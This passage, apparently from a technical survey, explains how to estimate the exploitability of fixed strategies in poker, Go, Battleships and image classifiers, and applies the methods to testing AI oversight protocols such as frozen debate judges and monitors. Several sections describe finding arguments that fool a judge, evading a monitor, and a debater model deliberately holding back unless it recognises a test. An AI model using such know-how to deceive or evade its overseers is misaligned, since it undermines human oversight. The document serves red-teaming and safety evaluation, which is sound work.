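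Milec and colleagues also compared the two methods on a newer version of Slumbot, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mBB/h and LBR won 1,388 ± 150. An opponent that Timbers and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning won 1,259. Making LBR wait until the last two rounds no longer helped, so a setting that works well against one program may not work against its successor.

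### Keeping the opponent's strategy beyond the search

CDBR's guarantee comes from the pessimistic assumption that the opponent will make no mistakes after the search ends. This assumption also limits what CDBR can find, and it is an odd one for testing, since the tester knows the opponent's strategy for the whole game.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses that knowledge. Its method, ABD, gives the responder a small portfolio of ready-made strategies. Where the search stops, the responder picks one to play for the rest of the game, while the opponent continues with its own known strategy. ABD can estimate the payoff of each choice by playing the game to the end several times and averaging the payoffs.

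A setting p controls how much the responder relies on its knowledge of the opponent. With probability p it faces the known strategy, and otherwise a worst-case opponent, so a lower p protects it in case its information is wrong. To measure how exploitable a fixed strategy is, a tester sets p = 1, and a single pass of backward induction then solves the search. In poker, the search also only has to cover the opponent's possible hands, because the responder knows its own.

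If the payoff estimates are exact, ABD with p = 1 does at least as well as the best single strategy in its portfolio, because each new search can keep the previous plan and replaces it only with one that is at least as good. With a poor portfolio, ABD can still miss an opportunity that depends on a follow-up none of the strategies contains.

A tiny version of Battleships shows how ABD differs from CDBR. Each player hides a one-cell ship on a two-by-two board, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last. The best response is to hide the ship there, which wins every time. CDBR scored only 0.25, the game value, when it searched one or two opponent moves ahead. It treated the opponent's later shots as optimal, so the corner looked no safer than any other cell. CDBR had to search three moves ahead to find the winning placement and score 1, while ABD found it by searching one move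 ahead.

In Leduc poker, Milec and colleagues used a portfolio of only two strategies, one very cautious and one very aggressive. They tested the method against four deliberately flawed opponents and 1,000 randomly generated ones:

| Opponent in Leduc poker | CDBR's winnings | ABD's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds in round one, bets or calls in round two | 1 | 2.3 |
| Bets or calls in round one, checks or folds in round two | 5 | 5 |
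| Like the first, but folds in round two if it cannot bet | 1 | 4.2 |
| Like the second, with the same change to its folding | 3 | 5 |
| Average over 1,000 random strategies | 2.475 | 2.536 |

The largest gains came against opponents whose mistakes were concentrated late in the game, where CDBR could not detect them. Against random strategies, which make mistakes throughout, the improvement was only about 2.5%. How much ABD helps therefore depends on where a strategy's weaknesses are, which a tester usually does not know in advance.

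The method also found the safe corner in a five-by-five version of Battleships with more than 10⁵⁰ possible courses of play. Milec and colleagues then made the opponent less predictable by having it sometimes shoot at the corner earlier. ABD still chose the right placement in 83% of 100 trials with one simulated game per estimate, and in every trial with five. These opponents had one simple flaw and the portfolio suited the game, so more complicated weaknesses may need many more simulations.

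### Short search against a judge

A tester could use the same methods in a debate with a frozen judge. The judge has no hidden cards, so the tester doesn't need to track a range. In the counterpart of LBR, the tester would get the judge's verdict after each candidate argument and choose the most persuasive argument, as if the debate ended there.

Suppose a debater defending a wrong answer has two turns. The judge would accept the answer with probability 40% after a bold opening claim and 20% after an opening that admits a small mistake. The best second turn raises these probabilities to 45% and 70%, because this judge trusts debaters who admit mistakes. A search that looks one turn ahead opens with the bold claim and measures an error rate of 45%, although the worst case is 70%.

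The tester could find the stronger attack by playing out complete debates from each opening and having the real judge decide them. ABD does this, but it works only if one of the simulated second turns makes good use of the admission. The tester also has to include the attack's opening among the candidates. Otherwise, the search cannot find the attack however far ahead it looks, just as LBR could not exploit Full Cards when using only the two bet sizes already built into the program.

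## Approximating a best response by training an opponent

Local best response relies on a guess about what happens after its search ends, and a guess that works in poker may fail in other games. Testers can instead train an opponent, often called an exploiter, against the fixed strategy. The exploiter learns from experience how each situation tends to turn out.

### Why fixing one player makes this an ordinary learning problem

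Reinforcement learning works best when the learner's environment follows rules that do not change. When two players learn at the same time, each one's progress changes the problem for the other. Fixing one player's strategy turns that player's choices into chance events, as in the exact calculation, so the exploiter faces a stable, single-player problem.

Suppose the exploiter is at information set s and takes action a. If σ is the fixed strategy, the probability that the exploiter next finds itself at information set s′ is

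$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{h \in s} \Pr(h \mid s)\, P_\sigma(s' \mid h,a)$$

where h runs over the situations that the exploiter cannot tell apart. Both factors depend on the rules of the game and on σ, and neither changes as the exploiter learns. The policy that earns the most reward in this single-player problem is exactly a best response to σ.

Training usually ends before the exploiter reaches that policy. But a partly trained exploiter is still a legal strategy, so its average winnings are a lower bound on a best response's winnings, as with LBR. Testers can train the exploiter with any standard learning algorithm. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit hold'em programs, includes a trained opponent of this kind alongside LBR.

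### Search with sampled hidden states

The method that Timbers and colleagues developed, ISMCTS-BR, combines training with search. It adapts AlphaZero, so a neural network guides the search and then learns from the results. Before each action, the exploiter runs many simulations, each in four steps:

1. It draws a hidden situation, such as the opponent's cards, from the exact probabilities given everything it has observed. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities, as in LBR.
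2. It plays forward from there. On its own turns, it favours actions that did well in earlier simulations, that the network recommends or that it has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, it draws an action from the fixed strategy.
3. When it reaches a situation that is new to the search, it stops and uses the network's estimate of the payoff. If the game ends first, it uses the real payoff.
4. It adds the result to the running averages for the information sets it passed through.

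The exploiter then chooses its real action according to how often the simulations chose each one. The network has two outputs, an expected payoff v and a probability p(a) for each action. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the payoff at the end of the game and π(a) is the share of simulations that chose action a. The last term keeps the weights small. The network thus learns to predict the results of the search, which makes the next search more effective.

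The card game with one bet shows why the sampling in the first step matters. Suppose the bettor always bets with the high card and bluffs with the low card a fifth of the time. After a bet, the probability of a low card is (1/5)/(1 + 1/5) = 1/6, so calling is worth 1/6 × 3 − 5/6 × 1 = −1/3 and the caller should fold. A search that drew the two cards equally often, as in the original deal, would estimate the value of calling as +1 and choose to call every time. Timbers and colleagues note that the standard version of this search neither samples from the correct probabilities nor converges to an exact best response.

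Calculating those probabilities is practical only if the hidden situations are few enough to store. The exploiter also needs the strategy's action probabilities. If the tester can observe only the actions, they can estimate the probabilities from repeated queries or train a second network to imitate the strategy. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter, but the bound remains valid as long as the exploiter plays the final games against the real strategy.

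### Tests with a known answer

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games where they could compute the exact answer. Against players who act at random, the exploiter recovered 98% of the true value in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in three small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel, and 96% to 99% on small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. It also recovered 94.9% to 99.9% against strategies that a solving algorithm had improved for ten rounds in Goofspiel and Scotland Yard. Percentages are less informative for strategies closer to optimal, because their exploitability is so small that even a tiny absolute shortfall can be a large share of it.

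In limit hold'em, they compared the exploiter with LBR on three very simple players. The figures are NashConv in mBB/h, which is twice the exploitability per hand.

| Fixed player | Trained exploiter | LBR | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Acts at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

LBR recovered 99% of the exact value against the player who always calls, slightly more than the exploiter's 97%. Its assumption that nobody will bet or fold later fits that player exactly. The assumption is wrong for random play, where LBR recovered only 65% and the exploiter 90%.

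Training takes a lot of compute. Each experiment needed roughly 128 specialised processors to play the games and four more to update the network. When a game is small enough to solve exactly, training an exploiter is useful mainly for checking that the training works.

Slumbot was a harder test. Its developer helped Timbers and colleagues reconstruct the 2016 version, and their exploiter won 1,259 mBB/h from it using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. LBR had won less than this from the original when it could bet in every round, but it won 4,020 mBB/h with the same four actions when it had to check or call in the first two rounds. The exploiter could also have checked or called in those rounds, so if the reconstruction was faithful, the exploiter's training missed at least 2,761 mBB/h of possible winnings. A tester who can run both methods should do so and report the higher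 figure.

### Getting the first win

An exploiter that starts from random play may lose every game against a strong program, so all its actions look equally bad. If it wins one game in a million by luck, it has only about a 10% chance of winning even once in 100,000 training games.

One solution is to make the target weaker at first, as Timbers and colleagues did in Go. Their exploiter initially won about 20% of games against one AlphaZero-style program and 40% against another. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move but had learned to evaluate positions differently. They then tried a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult targets, in which the program ran one simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The exploiter kept what it had learned at each stage, and they report a win rate of around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave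 and colleagues, 2022) cites the same results as 90% against the program without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Both accounts imply that the first estimates of exploitability were far too low.

In the first estimates, the weaker of the two programs also seemed safer. It won only 23% of its games against the other program, but lost to the exploiter half as often. Timbers and colleagues use this to argue that developers should not choose between programs by match results alone. The advice is sound, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the exploiter's later jump to a much higher win rate shows that a figure of 20% or 40% may reflect the exploiter's training more than the program's exploitability.

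Another solution is to start with an exploiter that already plays reasonably well. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *VGC-Bench*, a benchmark for programs that play competitive Pokémon. They trained a network to imitate people's moves in recorded battles, then trained it further against each target. Wang and colleagues started from random play, but also trained their exploiter to predict details such as which player would own each point on the Go board at the end of the game. This allowed it to learn even from games it lost.

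### Superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but did not use its weights directly. The exploiter's search modeled KataGo as playing moves straight from its network, without searching. This was often wrong, but simulating KataGo's search in full would have multiplied the computation by the amount of search KataGo did. They trained the exploiter on a curriculum of successively later KataGo checkpoints, then gave KataGo more search.

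Wang and colleagues' first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the exploiter. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this patched version and got an exploiter that used a quite different method. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The new exploiter also worked against the unpatched KataGo. In the table, a visit is one step of KataGo's search.

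| KataGo's search per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for an opponent trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

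Wang and colleagues show that their exploiter loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its wins therefore don't come from being better at Go. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from the exploiter's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. People have since used the method to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But when Wang and colleagues ran the exploiter against those two programs without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A tester who relied on those figures would have badly underestimated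 how exploitable the programs were.

### What happened after the programs were defended

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that start from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% of the total. The exploiter's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, using about half the compute of its original training. After that, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

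Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued training on known attacks. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo to resist the latest exploiter and training the exploiter to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of the type of neural network in KataGo and similar programs, in case that type caused the weakness. They then trained new exploiters against each defence.

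| Defended program | New exploiter's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The exploiter in the first row used 6% as much computing as its target's training. The two that beat the program from the nine rounds used less than 5% and 26%. Four of the five won with variations on the ring attack that would make little difference to a human defender. The exploiter in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

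All three defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and defending against any one known exploiter took little computing. During the nine rounds, the attacking side needed 18 times as much computing as the defending side. At 16 visits or more, each new version of the program usually beat the exploiter it had just trained against, and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues could learn little from these wins about how the program would do against new attacks. Similarly, anyone who retrains a judge on the arguments that once fooled it should test it with a newly trained debater, because the old arguments will probably make it look safer than it is.

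Some of the exploiters in the nine rounds also did poorly against the version they were training to beat. The last exploiter, which trained for longer, beat every version, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters had got stuck in training. A tester who looked only at the rounds where exploiters did poorly might have concluded that the program had become robust.

### Training several exploiters

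Since one exploiter may get stuck, testers can train several and report the best result. Holeček and Lisý trained ten exploiters against each program they tested in larger games, changing only the random starting point. The average result was always lower than the best one, but the same training method was least exploitable by either measure.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with very many players, uses three learning algorithms and takes the highest result. The two weaker algorithms each reached at least 97% of the strongest one's result in two of the games, and at least 94% in a third. Further training changed the results by less than 1%. This agreement suggests that the algorithms have found the best strategies they can, but it is weaker evidence that no better strategy exists, since all three may fail to explore the same unusual one.

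Searching for situations in which a program plays badly takes less compute than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which collects a varied set of these situations. They can help a developer find faults, but a bad move in a given situation raises exploitability only if an opponent can bring that situation about.

### Training effort as a measure of strength

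Training an exploiter shows how much training it takes to beat a strategy, as well as how much the exploiter can win. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against a player who always folds and against a strategy that a solving algorithm had improved for seven rounds. The exact exploitabilities were almost the same, 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the second strategy.

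Tseng and colleagues use "training-compute robustness" to mean the amount of computing needed to train an exploiter that can defeat a program. They found that this amount depends heavily on the test conditions. After 500 days of training on one graphics processor, a new exploiter was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits against the program from the nine rounds. The original exploiter had needed longer to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, however, the new exploiter levelled off at 4% after about 1,400 processor-days, whereas the original had reached 97% against the undefended program. The defence therefore helped only when the program also searched a lot.

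Testers more often fix the amount of training and compare how much the exploiters win. Angliss and colleagues did this for four Pokémon programs, which had trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 different teams. The program trained with one team was their strongest when playing with that team. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But after 3 million training steps, exploiters won approximately 100% of games against each of the four programs. The expert's losses did not show how exploitable the program was, though strong human players began to find its weaknesses after enough games in a row.

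Since all four programs lost nearly every game, we cannot rank them by final win rate. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *FightLadder* with programs that play the fighting game Street Fighter. The best programs from five training methods had Elo ratings between 1079 and 1682 when playing on the left side of the screen, yet exploiters won between 94% and 100% of games against them. An optimal player would lose only half, so all five were close to the maximum possible exploitability. To keep comparisons fair, Li, Ding and colleagues recommend using the same learning algorithm and settings for every target. Even then, a program may do well only because its weaknesses are hard for that algorithm to find.

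The same problem complicates the more encouraging results for Solly, the liar's poker program. *Beyond Reasoning* trains each exploiter for 1 million steps against a fixed version of Solly. The fall in exploiters' winnings described earlier, from about 1.0 to 0.25 units per round, was in the three-player game, and the early version of Solly had trained for only 10,000 steps. Each exploiter in that game faced two copies of Solly, so its winnings don't measure exploitability as usually defined for two-player games. In a two-player game, the exploiter won about 0.12 units per hand.

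A network with layers four times as large did no better, so network capacity probably did not limit the exploiters. Longer training or a different algorithm might still have raised their winnings. With a fixed training budget, the fall from 1.0 to 0.25 could mean that Solly's weaknesses became smaller, harder to find, or both. If they only became harder to find, an opponent with a larger training budget might win as much from the later versions as from the early one.

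## How far an approximate best response can fall short, and how to check it

A trained exploiter won 1,259 mBB/h from Slumbot and LBR won 4,020, but nobody knows how much more a true best response would win. Testers can rarely measure this shortfall directly, but they can separate its possible causes and run checks that are sensitive to different causes.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Let b be what a true best response would win on average against a fixed strategy, and m what the tester measured. Two other quantities help to explain the gap. One is b_L, the most that any opponent could win using only the actions on the tester's list. The other is x, the true average of the exploiter that the tester ended up with. Then

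$$b - m = (b - b_L) + (b_L - x) + (x - m)$$

The first bracket is the loss from leaving actions off the list, and the second is the loss from searching badly among the listed ones. Neither can be negative if the exploiter follows the rules and uses only listed actions. The third bracket is sampling error, which can be positive or negative, so it can make a strategy look more exploitable than it is.

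The search itself can go wrong in four ways, which makes six sources of error in all:

- Actions left off the list: the best response needs an action that the search cannot consider. When LBR could only fold or call, it won nothing from a player who always calls, although Lisý and Bowling calculate that a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand.
- Too short a horizon: the search stops before the benefit of a good action appears, as when CDBR overlooked the safe corner in Battleships.
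- Failed optimisation: the exploiter gets useful feedback but settles on a poor strategy. In an early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that won only 69% of the possible amount from a player who always calls.
- No initial success: the exploiter never wins by chance, so it has nothing to learn from, which is the probable reason that the chess exploiter failed.
- Wrong beliefs about the hidden state: the exploiter misjudges what the opponent is likely to hold. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested a Leduc poker program that played a best response to a partial estimate of its opponent's strategy, and against one opponent it came out at −0.66 chips per hand.
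- Sampling error: an average over a limited number of trials differs from the true one. LBR's result of 1,981 mBB/h against a version of Full Cards had a margin of ±224, because the program was slow to query and Lisý and Bowling played fewer hands.

LBR's results against Full Cards show how large the brackets can be. With only the program's own two bet sizes on the list, poor search lowered the result by about 626 mBB/h, and leaving out the other bet sizes lowered it by at least 2,313 mBB/h. More computation can shrink only the second bracket and more hands only the third, so neither would have revealed the largest error, which came from the missing bet sizes.

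### Why lower bounds cannot rank two protocols

Suppose an AI system can do harm through three channels, A, B and C, and an overseer can inspect one of them. Undetected harm on any channel is a loss of 1. The overseer's best strategy is to inspect each channel a third of the time, which gives a worst-case loss of 2/3.

A narrow overseer inspects A and B 50% of the time each and never inspects C. A broad overseer inspects A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. The tester does not know C exists, so it tries only A and B.

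| | Narrow overseer | Broad overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from harm on A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss from harm on B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss from harm on C (untested) | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Measured worst-case loss** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **True worst-case loss** | 1 | 0.7 |
| **True exploitability** | 1/3 | 1/30 |

The narrow overseer looks safer in the test, but its true exploitability is ten times higher. This mistake could easily happen in practice, because a designer who has not thought of C will spend every inspection on A and B, and may then give the tester the same list of channels.

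Both measured figures are correct lower bounds, but they don't limit how much more exploitable each overseer might be. To show that one protocol is less exploitable than another, a tester needs an upper bound on the first protocol's exploitability that is below the lower bound on the second's.

Lisý and Bowling's tests on three very simple poker players show that the players' ranking by measured exploitability can depend on the search used. One player always calls, one calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, and one picks any legal action at random. The table gives the winnings of local best response (LBR) against each player, in big blinds per hand.

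| LBR's options | Always calls | Calls or raises | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold and call, last two rounds | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets too, all rounds | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets too, last two rounds | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

When LBR can only fold or call, the player who always calls looks unexploitable. Once LBR can also bet, that player looks about twice as exploitable as the one who sometimes raises. Lisý and Bowling suggest that the raising player is in fact less exploitable, because its raises force LBR to fold or to commit chips early. That explains why LBR wins less against it, but a better opponent might cope with the raises. The exact figure for the player who always calls is about 50, but the 24.4 for the raising player is only a lower bound, so even the last row doesn't show which player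 is more exploitable.

### Testing the search on known strategies

A tester can run the search on a strategy whose exploitability is already known and measure how much of it the search finds. Players who always call or who act at random are convenient for this, but success against one may not carry over to another. In the early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues recovered 98.9% of the exact value against random play and 69% against the player who always calls. In the later version, whose figures appear in the previous section, they recovered 90% against random play and 97% against the player who always calls.

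A known exact answer can also help locate the cause of a shortfall. In Leduc poker, the exact NashConv of random play is 4.74. The early exploiter found 4.72 when it stored its estimates in a table, but only 4.07 when it used a neural network. The game and the target were the same in both cases, so the network probably caused most of the shortfall.

Testers should also try a strategy that is almost optimal. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in Leduc poker, describes one with an exploitability below 10⁻⁶, computed with a million iterations of a standard solving algorithm. Except by luck, no opponent can legally win noticeably more than the game value against it. An exploiter that appears to do so must be breaking the rules, for instance because a bug lets its search use the opponent's real cards. Testers could then add small errors to the strategy to find the smallest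 weakness the search can detect.

### Shrinking the game

If the real game is too large, the tester can make a smaller version in which the exact best response can be computed, and run the same search there. The exact calculation is often very fast. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues needed 30 microseconds to compute an exact best response and 150 seconds to approximate one.

A method that works in a small game may fail in a large one. Rudolph and colleagues point out that players in games like Leduc poker meet the same few situations repeatedly, so success depends on learning very precise probabilities for each. In a large game, a player has to act sensibly in many situations that it never met in training. Their argument is about algorithms that learn to play well, but it also applies to exploiters, which learn in the same way.

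Testing an exploiter on several sizes of a game is more informative than testing it on one small game. Liar's dice has 1,024 information sets with one four-sided die per player, 24,576 with one six-sided die and 15.7 million with two five-sided dice, and the exact best-response value can be calculated for all three. If an exploiter finds 99% of the true value in the smallest version, 95% in the next and 70% in the largest, the tester has good reason to distrust the exploiter's results in even larger versions.

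The small version should contain the complete strategy, because details of its construction that seem minor can greatly change how exploitable it is. Li and Huang compared two ways of combining equilibrium play with a reply to an estimated opponent, using the same estimate with the same weight in both. The first chose at random, for each hand, between the equilibrium strategy and a best response to the estimate, and its exploitability was 2.04. The second solved a modified game in which the opponent followed the estimate only part of the time, and its exploitability was 0.15. Li and Huang therefore compute an exact best response to each finished strategy before using it, and allow no changes afterwards.

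In a debate, a tester could restrict the speaker to 200 prepared openings and 200 prepared follow-ups. That gives 40,000 combinations per question, few enough to run the judge on all of them and find the one it is most likely to accept. The tester would then run the search on the same 400 texts and measure how close it comes to that best combination. This would test the search's horizon and optimisation, but not whether it would generate the best argument itself, because the texts are supplied.

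### Adding compute

Testers often increase search or training until the exploiter stops improving. If it is still improving, that is evidence that the current estimate of exploitability is too low. A plateau is much harder to interpret, because the exploiter may have found the best response or may be stuck.

CDBR got stuck in this way in Milec and colleagues' two-by-two Battleships game. Searches one and two moves ahead both scored exactly the game value, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the opponent was unexploitable, even though a three-move search won every time.

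Training can produce the same pattern if the exploiter has to discover an attack by luck. Suppose the attack turns up in one training game out of 100,000. A tester who trains for 10,000 games and then continues to 20,000 has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, and so of getting the same result both times.

Repeating a search has a similar limitation. Timbers and colleagues ran their chess exploiter three times and got similar results, which made an unlucky random start a less likely explanation for its failures against the later versions of the program. But all three runs used the same method and had the same difficulty getting a first win, so their agreement is little evidence of whether a different method would have won.

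A plateau is more convincing if it persists when the tester changes the kind of search as well as the amount, for example by trying different starting strategies, allowing a longer list of actions, or using an exploiter that has already learned to beat a weaker target.

### Planting a weakness

Milec and colleagues deliberately gave the Battleships opponent a weakness, so they knew what a successful search should find. Researchers who study image classifiers have turned this idea into a systematic test.

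An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The altered image must stay within a fixed distance of the original, usually written ε. Developers who propose a defence normally attack it themselves and report its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. Their attack is an approximate best response to the defence, so a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

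Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a way to detect weak attacks, which they call the binarization test. For each image in the test, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many random alterations of the image. Some are well inside the limit ε and the others are exactly at it.
2. Run all of them through the defended classifier, stopping before its last layer, and record the results.
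3. Train a new last layer with only two labels, one for the original image and the inner alterations and one for the alterations at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the developers' original attack on the modified classifier and see whether it finds an allowed alteration that changes the label.

Such an alteration must exist, because every alteration at the limit has a different label from the original image. Most of the defended classifier is unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack before will probably still hinder it. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

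The test also has to be suitably hard. Zimmermann and colleagues run a control that picks alterations at random, with about as many attempts as the attack had. If random guessing does as well as the attack, passing the test is not evidence that the attack is strong. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack can't do that on any version, it has failed. Even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard, since the planted weakness may be harder to find than the real ones.

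Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack might pass the ordinary test while ignoring the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test in which the attack must find an alteration that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests. The same pair of tests would suit an exploiter that has to persuade a judge without alerting a monitor.

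Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. For one of the 11, the attack scored only 0.04, and they found in the code that part of the classifier kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and ran the attack for longer, it scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences, so the failure rate of 11 out of 13 is not an estimate for the field as a whole. It shows that the test catches most bad evaluations, though the test missed two. In one, the developers had run a sound attack with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time,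 and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, so an attack can be good enough to expose a bad defence and still miss a lot. When an attack fails the test, the weaknesses it found are still real, but its failure to find more is not evidence that there are no others.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later used the test on a defence that had seemed promising. It had seemed so partly because AutoAttack, a well-regarded collection of automatic attacks, had made limited progress against it. The original evaluation found the planted weakness only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then built stronger attacks from known techniques. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each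 of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row before.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Standard attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Prepared on a simplified copy of the classifier | 32.6% |
| Averaging over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
| Further adjustments, including more steps | 11.3% |

The most effective of the three additions to the standard attack was working on a copy without the component that had obstructed the search. Zhang and colleagues also found that averaging over more than about 100 random choices brought no consistent improvement, so more computation of the same kind would not have been enough.

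Their own first attempt had a serious error in the opposite direction. Each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final alterations could be ten times larger than the rules allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. An exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability only if it plays legally, so Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished attacks and checking them with a separate program that contains only the original defence and the rules.

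A tester could adapt the method to a frozen judge by training copies of the judge to accept wrong answers that come with one type of argument, such as an appeal to a certain theorem. If the debater's training finds the planted weakness in 12 of 20 copies, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This would also help to expose a debater model that deliberately holds back, unless the model recognises the test. But the rate only applies to weaknesses like the planted ones, and the judge's real weaknesses may be ones that testers wouldn't think to plant.

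### Choosing the best of many exploiters

Training several exploiters and reporting the most successful one is sensible, but the reported score will tend to be too high. Suppose a tester runs 20 exploiters for 100 trials each, and each has a 10% chance of fooling the judge in any trial. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 16% by chance alone. The tester would then report a "lower bound" that is higher than the true success rate of every exploiter.

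The solution is to choose the exploiter on one set of trials and score it on another. In this example, the winner's score on fresh trials would average 10%. *OpenHoldem* does this by training the exploiter first and then measuring its winnings in new matches. Rudolph and colleagues faced the opposite bias. They were selecting the training settings with the lowest exploitability, and luck would have made that exploitability look too low, so they trained the selected settings again from ten fresh random starts.

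If fresh trials are impractical, the tester can widen the confidence intervals. With 20 exploiters, giving each a 99.75% interval keeps the chance that any interval misses its true value at or below 5%. Li and Huang do this when they monitor 30 features of an opponent's play, allowing each a thirtieth of the total 5% error. They also use intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at the data. With ordinary intervals, a tester who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks impressive will overstate it.

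Reporting only the highest of several results matters less when the effect is large. Lisý and Bowling tried several versions of LBR on each poker program, and the best version typically won thousands of mBB/h, with margins of error of about 150. Choosing the highest can therefore have exaggerated their results only slightly. If a judge makes few errors, however, luck could account for all of its measured exploitability.

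The fresh trials should usually include fresh questions, because a debater may have learned arguments that work only on the questions it trained on. Its success on those questions is real, but it does not show how the judge would do on others.

### No failures in n trials

Sometimes an exploiter never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

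$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the protocol never fails in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, which is rarely practical if people have to judge each one.

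The trials also have to be independent. If a tester puts 100 questions to a judge 30 times each, the judge gives 3,000 verdicts, but they aren't independent, because a judge that resists an argument once will probably resist it again on the same question. The effective number of trials for estimating the rate across questions may be closer to 100, which gives a limit of 3%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the opponent that the tester ran. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter lost 1,000 straight games to the patched KataGo, which puts that exploiter's success rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But their next exploiter won every game against the same patched program when KataGo played without search.

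## Bounding exploitability from above

To show that an oversight protocol is safe, we have to show that no opponent, including those nobody has trained, can make the overseer lose more than some amount U on average. This requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A search for exploits gives only a lower bound, because even when it finds the best response, we can't tell from the result whether it did so or got stuck.

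To bound exploitability as well, a tester needs a lower bound ℓ on an optimal overseer's worst-case loss. Exploitability is then at most U − ℓ. If losses are never negative, ℓ = 0 works, so an upper bound on the worst-case loss is also an upper bound on exploitability.

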